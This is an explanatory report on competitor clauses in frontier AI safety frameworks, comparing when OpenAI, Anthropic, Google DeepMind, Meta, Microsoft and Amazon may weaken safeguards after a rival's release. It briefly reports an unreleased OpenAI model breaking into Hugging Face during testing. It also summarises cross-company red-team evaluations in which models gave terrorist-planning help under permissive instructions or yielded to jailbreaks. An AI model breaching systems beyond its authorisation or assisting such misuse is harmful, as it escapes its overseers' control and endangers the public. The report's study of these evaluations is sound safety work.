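# Releasing high-risk AI models after a rival has released a similar one: competitor clauses in frontier safety frameworks

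## What do safety frameworks require before a dangerous model is released?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Companies write, apply and amend these policies themselves, although a few governments have begun to turn parts of them into law. Several frameworks contain an exception called a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what models other developers have released or how well they protect them.

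### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

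Under most of the frameworks, if a model is found to have a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called the capability threshold. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, running classifiers that catch misuse, limiting who gets access, monitoring use, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

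Companies designed the rules this way because most of the dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report argues that fixing the trigger in advance lets a company avoid both adding safeguards too early and starting on them too late. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also describes two checks. A company first asks whether the model can do the dangerous thing at all. If it can, the company then asks whether the model is acceptable to release, or to train further, with its safeguards switched on.

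### High and Critical capability

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, has two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat with no ready precedent.

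In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control, or if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

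A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders do not yet know about) in many hardened and important systems without human guidance. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra became the first model it designated Critical, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

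Other companies set similar thresholds under different names. In version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold in biology was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. CBRN-4 was the nearest equivalent to Critical, but it concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, whereas OpenAI's definition refers to a single expert. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which are easily confused with OpenAI's Critical. The level that METR quotes from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, "CBRN uplift level 1", concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, so it is closer to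 OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Google DeepMind also defines the level by the additional harm expected from such help, whereas OpenAI defines High by what a person could newly do. Because of these differences, a model could plausibly cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### Capability and residual risk

High and Critical describe a model's capability, not how dangerous the released product is. To measure capability, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might eventually get out of the model. A model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen is High when its training ends, and it is still High after OpenAI has taught it to refuse, added classifiers and begun to watch for suspicious accounts.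 These safeguards change the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place.

OpenAI assesses residual risk in a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. For misuse by customers, OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument: that attackers cannot get dangerous answers out of the model, that monitors will stop them before the harm grows too large, or that the people who have access will not misuse it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, can then recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

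The required safeguards also depend on the area. OpenAI must have security controls for a model rated High in biology and, before external release, protections against misuse, but version 2 lists only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement. A customer or rival therefore can't tell which protections a model has from a "High" rating alone.

### How OpenAI's release rule changed

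Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI instead graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical before and after safeguards, by running the same evaluations on two versions of the model. It could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was "medium" or below, and continue developing it only if that grade was "high" or below.

OpenAI included a worked scenario about persuasion, which was then one of the areas it tracked. In it, a newly trained model scores "high" before safeguards. The team proposes measures to lower the score, leadership approves them, later tests put the safeguarded model at "medium", and the company may release it. A model with high-level abilities could therefore be released under the old rule too, if its score with safeguards was low enough. OpenAI (2025) still described the rule this way on 7 February, in an update on its voluntary commitments.

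Two months later OpenAI replaced it with Version 2, which has no "low" or "medium" level because, the company said, those levels had played no operational part in the work. High and Critical now describe capability alone. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the safeguards must do this during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Version 2 did not define a safeguards standard for Critical models. Until OpenAI had defined one, it was to halt further development of any model that reached that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model did.

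In OpenAI's 2023 release rule, "high" was a grade for the model with its safeguards on. In 2025 it became a description of what the model can do without them. It would therefore be a misreading to say that OpenAI used to refuse to release High models and now releases them, because "high" meant something different in each case.

The standard for release did change. Under the 2023 text, a model rated "medium" in biology could help experts create a known threat, but could not give meaningfully improved help to someone with basic training. Outsiders could therefore tell roughly what a released model was supposed to be unable to do. The new standard, "sufficiently minimize", sets no such limit and leaves the judgement to OpenAI. The new wording can still be defended, because a score for the safeguarded model captures refusals well but reflects little of the effect of protections outside the model,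 such as account monitoring, which may prevent much of the misuse. OpenAI had seen part of this problem in 2023, when its framework allowed for restricting a release to trusted parties. The text supports both the praise and the criticism in Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He found the new structure more sensible and the thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together clearer, but noted that OpenAI gave no level of assurance for its safeguards and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

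OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat was "critical". Version 2, from 2025, has no such entry under Critical, so the same model would count as High unless it met one of the other conditions for Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI lowered the threshold for Critical. The 2023 definition referred to exploits across all software projects, while the 2025 definition refers to exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems, which a model will reach sooner.

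Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework may soon be replaced. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 18 August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the use of sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access.

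### Full safeguards, lowered safeguards and none

Someone who hears that a company "will release a high-risk model if a rival does" could picture any of several quite different acts.

The frameworks are meant to ensure that companies release highly capable models with full safeguards, and such releases have become routine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI did the same at the higher threshold, strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions before it released GPT-6 Astra. These releases do not require a competitor clause, because the company has met its own standard or believes it has.

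Competitor clauses govern cases where a company releases a model with weaker safeguards than it would have required if a rival had not lowered its own. The model itself may be identical to one released under full safeguards. OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards only while the company stays more protective than the rival.

A third possibility is releasing a highly capable model with no safeguards, which OpenAI's clause does not allow. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, so OpenAI would need some safeguards even if the rival had none. The closest real case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the built-in safeguards and the developer cannot take the release back.

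### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The argument for lowering safeguards after a rival's release depends on how risk is measured. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm, whoever contributes to it. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline, the situation chosen for comparison. The same model can have a large marginal risk or almost none, depending on the baseline.

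Suppose a shop in a small town wants to start selling large firework rockets. The town would have 12 fires a year with one shop selling them and 13 with two.

| Baseline | Counterpart in AI | Fires before | Fires after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells fireworks | A world without AI | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| The town in 2023, with only sparklers on sale | An earlier year | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| The shop's present range of small fireworks | The company's last model | 6 | 12 | 6 |
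| A shop across the street already sells the rockets | A rival's model | 12 | 13 | 1 |

The rockets are the same in every row. If the shop across the street is selling them, the absolute risk once both shops do so is 13 fires a year, and the newcomer can truthfully say that it added one. So can the next ten shops, if each adds one more, and the town then has 23. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for many models that each add too little risk to cross a threshold alone but together can raise the total a great deal. The Forum also sees drawbacks to a baseline fixed in the past. It could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A fixed baseline would directly restrict the Forum's own members, which may affect its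 account of the drawbacks.

Companies have used all four comparisons. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 to represent a world without advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's biological threshold uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic, in the version that the Forum surveyed in June 2025, compared models without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline. OpenAI also compares new models with its own earlier ones to decide which need new safety measures. A model distilled or fine-tuned from one that was below High ordinarily needs no new measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Microsoft counts only what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asks whether a model enables outcomes that existing resources, including other companies' frontier models, do not.

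A single framework can also switch baselines between one step and the next. OpenAI decides whether a model is High in biology by comparing it with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release does not change that threshold. But when the Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, its listed inputs include the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A rival's release can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI decides a model needs, even when OpenAI has not invoked its competitor clause.

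## What do the clauses about competitors' releases permit?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written exceptions that allow them to apply weaker safeguards because of what other developers do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no such exception, but they compare a new model with what is already available when they decide whether it is dangerous, so a rival's release can keep the new model below the threshold. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) identified these six companies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They counted "at least six" among the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, though some of the six refer to competitors' models only by implication.

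### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no provision of this kind. The company added one in Version 2, in a short section on marginal risk. OpenAI starts from the possibility that another frontier developer might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. That could raise the risk of severe harm in the world, the company reasons, and limit how far it can bring the risk down by protecting its own models. OpenAI may then adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, on five conditions:

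1. It can rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
2. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
5. It shares information to validate the claim that they are more protective.

A rival could also trigger the clause without a release, by training a High model and using it only internally, though OpenAI would struggle to confirm this from outside. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day as the framework, mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system" and leaves out the promise to share information.

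OpenAI applies its own thresholds to the rival's model. A release could therefore trigger the clause even if the developer rated the model as harmless, provided OpenAI concluded that the model met OpenAI's definition of High. The baseline for comparing safeguards is also what OpenAI has committed to, rather than what it currently has in place.

The two models must be in the same capability area, so a rival's careless release in biology gives OpenAI no grounds for relaxing its protections in cybersecurity. But OpenAI does not require them to be at the same level. Suppose a rival releases a High cybersecurity model with few safeguards while OpenAI is preparing a Critical one. Under a literal reading, the rival's release meets the trigger. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent OpenAI from reducing its protections at all, because its model would give attackers capabilities that the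 rival's model could not.

How much protection OpenAI must keep depends on which rival it compares itself with. The clause refers to "the other AI developer", in the singular, and OpenAI does not explain what happens when several developers have released comparable models. OpenAI might then only have to be stricter than the least careful of them. If that developer has released an open-weight model, almost any protection at OpenAI would count as stricter. The fourth condition would then allow a steep reduction in protection, and only the second would limit it.

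A great deal therefore rests on OpenAI's own assessment of overall risk. The company promises information to support the claim that its safeguards are stricter than the rival's. It makes no such promise about the analysis behind its judgement that total risk will not meaningfully rise, and it doesn't name who would receive the information it does share. Nor does it define "rigorously confirm", "comparable" or "meaningfully". It sets no date on which an adjustment would expire, and no duty to restore the old safeguards if the rival tightens its own. (Whether any company could satisfy these conditions in practice is a separate question from what the wording permits.)

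The clause does not specify who must approve an adjustment, so under the framework's general rules the decision falls to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group taking part. The board can reverse the decision. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but the rules do not require an outside body to agree that the rival's safeguards are weak or that the reduction is harmless.

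OpenAI has a less demanding route through the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review of safeguards, which already takes rivals' models into account. That review does not require OpenAI to announce anything or to stay stricter than the rival. OpenAI also does not say whether a market full of badly protected models is a reason to relax safeguards or to take more care. If the group decided that lighter safeguards were sufficient because similar models were already on sale, OpenAI could argue that it had met its normal standard and had never needed the exception.

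On a stricter reading, the five conditions govern every reduction prompted by a rival's conduct, since otherwise OpenAI would have had little reason to write them. It is unclear from the wording which reading is right. Some of the reasoning might still become public, because OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasons for deploying major models and other decisive context, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise this material.

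### The report about "critical risk" models

The day after OpenAI published Version 2, Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. The article contrasted this with an earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk".

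They were right that the clause covers Critical models as well as High ones, but the sentence is otherwise misleading. The old "medium" limit applied to a model with its safeguards on, so it is not on the same scale as Critical. The clause also requires more than a rival releasing a similar model. It would not apply if the rival had protected its model as well as OpenAI had promised to protect its own.

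OpenAI also doesn't need a rival to release a similar model first, since its ordinary rule allowed it to release GPT-6 Astra. But a rival's conduct can change how much protection OpenAI requires.

Goldman and Kahn quoted the sentence in OpenAI's announcement about adjusting its requirements, but omitted the next sentence, which contains most of the conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned one of those conditions, that overall risk must not increase.

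There is a better argument for Fortune's reading than the one in its article. OpenAI was to halt development of Critical models until it had written a safeguards standard for them, and it lists this halt under "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If the halt counts as a safeguard requirement, a rival's unprotected Critical model might have allowed OpenAI to lift it before any standard existed. The more natural reading is that OpenAI may reduce safeguards it has already specified, but must specify them first, whatever a rival does. Even on the looser reading, OpenAI would have needed working safeguards stricter than the rival's. The question became less pressing in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* described the safeguards OpenAI requires for critical capabilities.

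Two critics told Fortune that they saw a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said the race was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. OpenAI uses the same phrase in the clause, saying it will stay stricter than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. That requirement prevents OpenAI from matching or undercutting a careless developer's safeguards, but if the developer keeps weakening them, OpenAI can keep weakening its own as long as they remain stricter.

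### Anthropic's exception from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic had a very narrow competitor provision from the start. In its September 2023 policy, as Williams and colleagues recount, the company said it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case in which a clearly bad actor was building up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and in which AI would help with the defence. Anthropic said it would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

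In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced this with a broader footnote. It applied if another actor passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was on track to do so imminently, without measures equivalent to the safeguards Anthropic required of itself, and if that actor's conduct posed a serious risk for the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still contained this wording.

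By 2024, Anthropic had changed both the scope of the exception and the reason for it. Under the 2023 text, the company would take more risk to avert a disaster, and its AI had to be useful for averting it. A competitor's release of a careless product would not have been enough. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic no longer had to be acting to avert a disaster. A competitor's careless product could be enough if it posed a serious risk, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would make little difference.

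The government's role also changed. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would have consulted officials before acting, giving them a chance to object. Under the later footnote, Anthropic would decide alone and also argue for regulation.

OpenAI's clause is tighter in most respects. If a rival were about to finish training a model able to help novices make biological weapons, and planned no serious protections, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards immediately because the rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI would have had to wait until the rival had developed the model, and then confirm that it had. Anthropic also set no minimum for its own safeguards relative to the rival's. It assumed in the clause that its added risk would be small, whereas OpenAI must assess the effect on overall risk in each case.

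The difference is less one-sided on disclosure. OpenAI promises to announce the adjustment, while Anthropic promised to acknowledge the total risk, including its own share, which is harder for a company to put in writing. Anthropic also promised to press for regulation, and OpenAI has no equivalent promise. Williams and colleagues describe the 2023 exception as a precursor of the later one. Anthropic dropped the footnote's framework in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.

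### Google DeepMind's February and September versions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether organisations "across the field adopt similar protocols". This reservation, which Williams and colleagues quote, did not specify a rival, model or dangerous ability. Taken literally, it would have let Google DeepMind decline to adopt any of its protocols because the rest of the industry had not adopted similar ones.

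The company removed that line in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025, but still observes that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. As written, this describes how safety works and does not permit anything by itself.

The relevant passage in Google DeepMind's framework covers security, meaning the protection of a model's weights against theft. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each capability threshold. It reserves the right to adjust that level if its understanding of the risks changes, for example when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or when the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

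Someone who wants to steal a dangerous capability can target the least protected copy. If another company has an equally capable model with weaker security, stronger security at Google DeepMind gives the world little extra protection. Google DeepMind draws that conclusion only for models that offer nothing meaningfully new, so the passage would not cover a model that was well ahead of the field.

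The September wording is narrower than February's, because it replaces a reservation about every protocol with one about security levels. It may also be easier to invoke, since February's wording depended on how the whole field behaved, which would be hard to establish, while a few comparable models with weaker security would be enough under September's. Google DeepMind sets no minimum security level in the passage, doesn't commit to announcing an adjustment, and doesn't say who would approve one. It is also unclear whether "publicly available" means models that anyone can download or models that anyone can use through a company's service. The second meaning fits the mention of weaker security better, since a downloadable model's weights have no protection left to compare.

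### How Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build the comparison into the threshold

Meta's framework, published in February 2025, defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it identifies. A model meets the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If criminals could carry out the same attack with a rival's product, Meta's model is not critical by this definition, however capable it is. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

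This mechanism differs from an exception, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose testers score, from 0 to 100, how close a tool can bring a novice to making a known pathogen. Tools from 2021 score 10. A rival's model, already on sale with weak safeguards, scores 60, and a company's new model scores 65. The company treats a model as dangerous if it adds at least 40 points.

If the company compares its model with the tools of 2021, the model adds 55 points and crosses the threshold, so the company must apply the full set of safeguards. To apply fewer because of the rival, it must invoke an exception. Under terms like OpenAI's, it must then confirm the facts, assess the effect on overall risk, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

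If the company compares its model with the rival's, the model adds 5 points and stays far below the threshold, so the framework does not require the safeguards for dangerous models. The company may still protect the model, but it has no required safeguards to lower and therefore no reduction to announce. The public would see only a low rating, which would be correct under the company's definition, whereas in the first case it would learn that the company had rated a model dangerous and then reduced its protections.

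The order of release also matters. The rival launched its model when nothing comparable was on sale, so under the same rule that model would have added 50 points and crossed the threshold. The full requirement therefore applies only to the first developer to reach a dangerous ability. If the rival withdrew its model from sale, the newcomer's unchanged model would cross the threshold too. If the rival had published the weights, it could not withdraw them, and the newcomer's low rating would be permanent.

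Under Meta's test, a model counts as critical only if it is necessary for the harm. If two companies released interchangeable models in the same week, each could find that the harm would be possible without its own model, so neither model would count as critical. Meta may not intend such a literal reading, but the definition allows it.

One company's low risk rating can also help another qualify for an exception. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, and Williams and colleagues point out that lighter safeguards on Meta's models could lead other companies to lower theirs. OpenAI would rate such a model against the tools available in 2021, not against rivals' current products. A model that Meta never classed as critical could therefore be High by OpenAI's definition, and its weak safeguards could meet the trigger for OpenAI's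 exception.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, gives less weight to what is already available. The company uses a "holistic" assessment to decide whether a model has one of the abilities it tracks, and at what level. It considers what the model adds to currently available tools and information, along with other factors such as the effect of safeguards around the model and of institutions that might stop a hazard from turning into harm. Microsoft mentions open-weight models by name, but a rival's closed model would have to count as one of the "tools". A comparable open-weight model could lower the rating but would not determine it alone, whereas under Meta's definition it would.

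Amazon's version, from the same month, is the vaguest. Its thresholds for weapons and for offensive cyber operations refer to material "uplift", or added help, beyond publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search. If Amazon means only tools of that sort, its threshold changes slowly. If existing tools include other companies' AI models, the threshold rises each time one of those companies releases a better model. Williams and colleagues conclude only that the phrase might include other models.

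### The terms compared

The entries below describe each provision by itself. A company's general rules on approval and publication may add to them.

| Framework | Trigger | What may be lowered | Minimum level kept | Disclosure | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards required in that capability area | Stricter than the other developer's | Public acknowledgement, and information showing that the safeguards are stricter | Under the general rules, the chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse |
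| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic's restrictions on itself | None stated | None stated | Anthropic, in consultation with governmental authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another actor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures, and poses a serious risk | Required safeguards | None stated | Acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI, and a case to the US government for regulation | Not stated |
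| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Adoption of the framework's protocols | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Security level for the model's weights | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | The harmful scenario could occur without Meta's model | The model's rating, which stays below critical | None stated | None stated | No exception to approve |
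| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already offer much of the ability | The model's rating, as one factor among several | None stated | None stated | No exception to approve |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Existing tools, possibly including rivals' models, already offer the help | The model's rating | None stated | None stated | No exception to approve |

OpenAI is the only company in the table that ties its minimum level of protection to the rival's, and the only one that promises to announce a reduction. These two conditions make its clause the most restrictive of the explicit exceptions. They may also explain why the clause drew more criticism than Meta's definition, which can have a larger effect without having to be declared.

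### Which versions apply in December 2026

For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the latest texts in the table are those that Williams and colleagues found in force in October 2025. Any of the four companies may have amended its policy since then. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had also published a framework by October 2025, but it was not among the six companies in which the brief identified a comparison with competitors. Because the brief's count was "at least six", xAI's absence is weak evidence that it makes no such comparison, and does not show what its policy is in December 2026.

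OpenAI's competitor clause appears to be still in force, though the company has announced that it will change the framework around it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The revision is to bring monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security together across training and release. OpenAI did not mention competitors' releases, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive. The clause dates from April 2025, although The Next Web reported at the time of the announcement that most of the framework dated from December 2023.

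OpenAI has continued to use the framework's ratings since then. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 framework announcement and described the threshold in much the same terms. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It also rated this model Critical, up from High for the previous version, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month OpenAI described new procedures, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee still helped review such decisions.

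Two other OpenAI documents from 2026 could be mistaken for the replacement. One is the Model Spec, which describes how models should behave and does not govern when OpenAI may release them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company reorganised it around five values on 29 October. The other is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It exists alongside the Preparedness Framework and contains no competitor clause.

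The May document may still limit how OpenAI can use the clause. In it, OpenAI says it will not release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures lower the risk enough. For the models the document covers, a reduction that met all five conditions would presumably have to pass this test too. What rivals do may affect the result, because OpenAI lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among its sources for assessing risk.

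OpenAI can revise or delete the clause through the same internal process that would approve its use. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

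## Does matching a rival's weaker safeguards leave total risk unchanged?

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their exceptions in much the same way. If another developer has already released a dangerous model with poor protection, strict safeguards at one careful company will not prevent much harm, so relaxing them will not cause much. For deliberate misuse, the full argument is:

1. The rival's model is as capable as the company's own in the dangerous area.
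2. The rival protects it less well.
3. People who want to do harm can use the rival's model, and will do so if the company's model refuses to help.
4. The company's safeguards therefore prevent few attacks, because most of the people they stop get the same help elsewhere.
5. Lowering those safeguards therefore adds little to the total risk.

The reasoning is sound if the rival's model is as capable, less protected and available to the same attackers. It also has a precedent in biosecurity. Williams and colleagues note that researchers in that field sometimes consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low if several others already work with the same virus, although regulators supervise those laboratories strictly.

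According to Williams and colleagues, a company relying on this argument must establish that the other model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. They found no framework that explains how the company would establish any of this.

### Is the rival's model as capable?

Companies struggle to answer this question even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of deployment and security safeguards than it had used before. It had only ruled out the need for the level above. Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway, as its policy allowed, and said it might remove the extra protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

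Anthropic reached this uncertain result with full access to the model. A company assessing a rival's closed model usually has only the access any customer has. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is well protected. They could consult the developer's model cards, papers and press releases, but Williams and colleagues warn that these may be incomplete, rely on tests that are not comparable, or exaggerate what the model can do.

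The consequences of a mistake also differ. If Anthropic was wrong about Claude Opus 4, it spent money on unnecessary protection and blocked some legitimate requests. A company that wrongly concludes that a rival's model has crossed a threshold removes protection from a model that may be more dangerous than anything else available. Anthropic could reasonably raise its safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The same degree of doubt about a rival's model would be a poor reason for a company to lower its own safeguards, and would not meet OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" the facts.

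Running the same dangerous tasks on both models, ideally through an outside body, would give better evidence. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did something close to this with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws from part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without resistance but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

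A company with one of those leading models could not use Kimi K3 to argue that total risk would stay the same. Kimi K3's safeguards were weak enough for that argument, but the model would help attackers much less than the company's own model would. Kimi K3 might still trigger OpenAI's clause, which does not require the two models to be equally capable.

### Are its safeguards weaker?

Many safeguards are invisible from outside, so a company could underestimate a rival's and lower its own without good reason. As part of the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic used classifiers to check requests and answers in real time. An outside tester might notice these when they blocked a reply, but would not see the classifiers that Anthropic ran offline or the more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that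 held the weights.

An outsider could also misjudge the safeguards that are visible. Anthropic designed its misuse protections to stop extended help with weapons, not to block single facts that are commonly available. Someone who extracted a few such facts might wrongly report that the safeguards had failed.

Anthropic published a description of these measures, from which a rival can learn what they are but not how well they work. Williams and colleagues found that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards. Two developers may also get equivalent protection from quite different techniques.

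In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and learned more than an ordinary outsider could. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, in which an AI agent held long simulated conversations with the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks, when the agent gave them background instructions that encouraged this. Usually a simple direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, while OpenAI's o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4.

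OpenAI (2025) tested how well Anthropic's Claude models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. The Claude models did less well overall than o3 and o4-mini, but in one scenario they performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

The tests could not have justified lowering safeguards, and neither company concluded that they did, though an executive who wanted to lower them could have cited either report. Anthropic had evidence that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI had evidence that Claude was easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's own reasoning models. But both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run, and Bowman and colleagues warned that those untested safeguards might stop much of the misuse in practice. They also had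 no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and did not attempt precise comparisons.

OpenAI likewise said it was not aiming for exact comparisons. One of its tests replayed attacks that people had developed against particular models. This can make another company's model look safer than it is, because nobody has searched for that model's own weaknesses.

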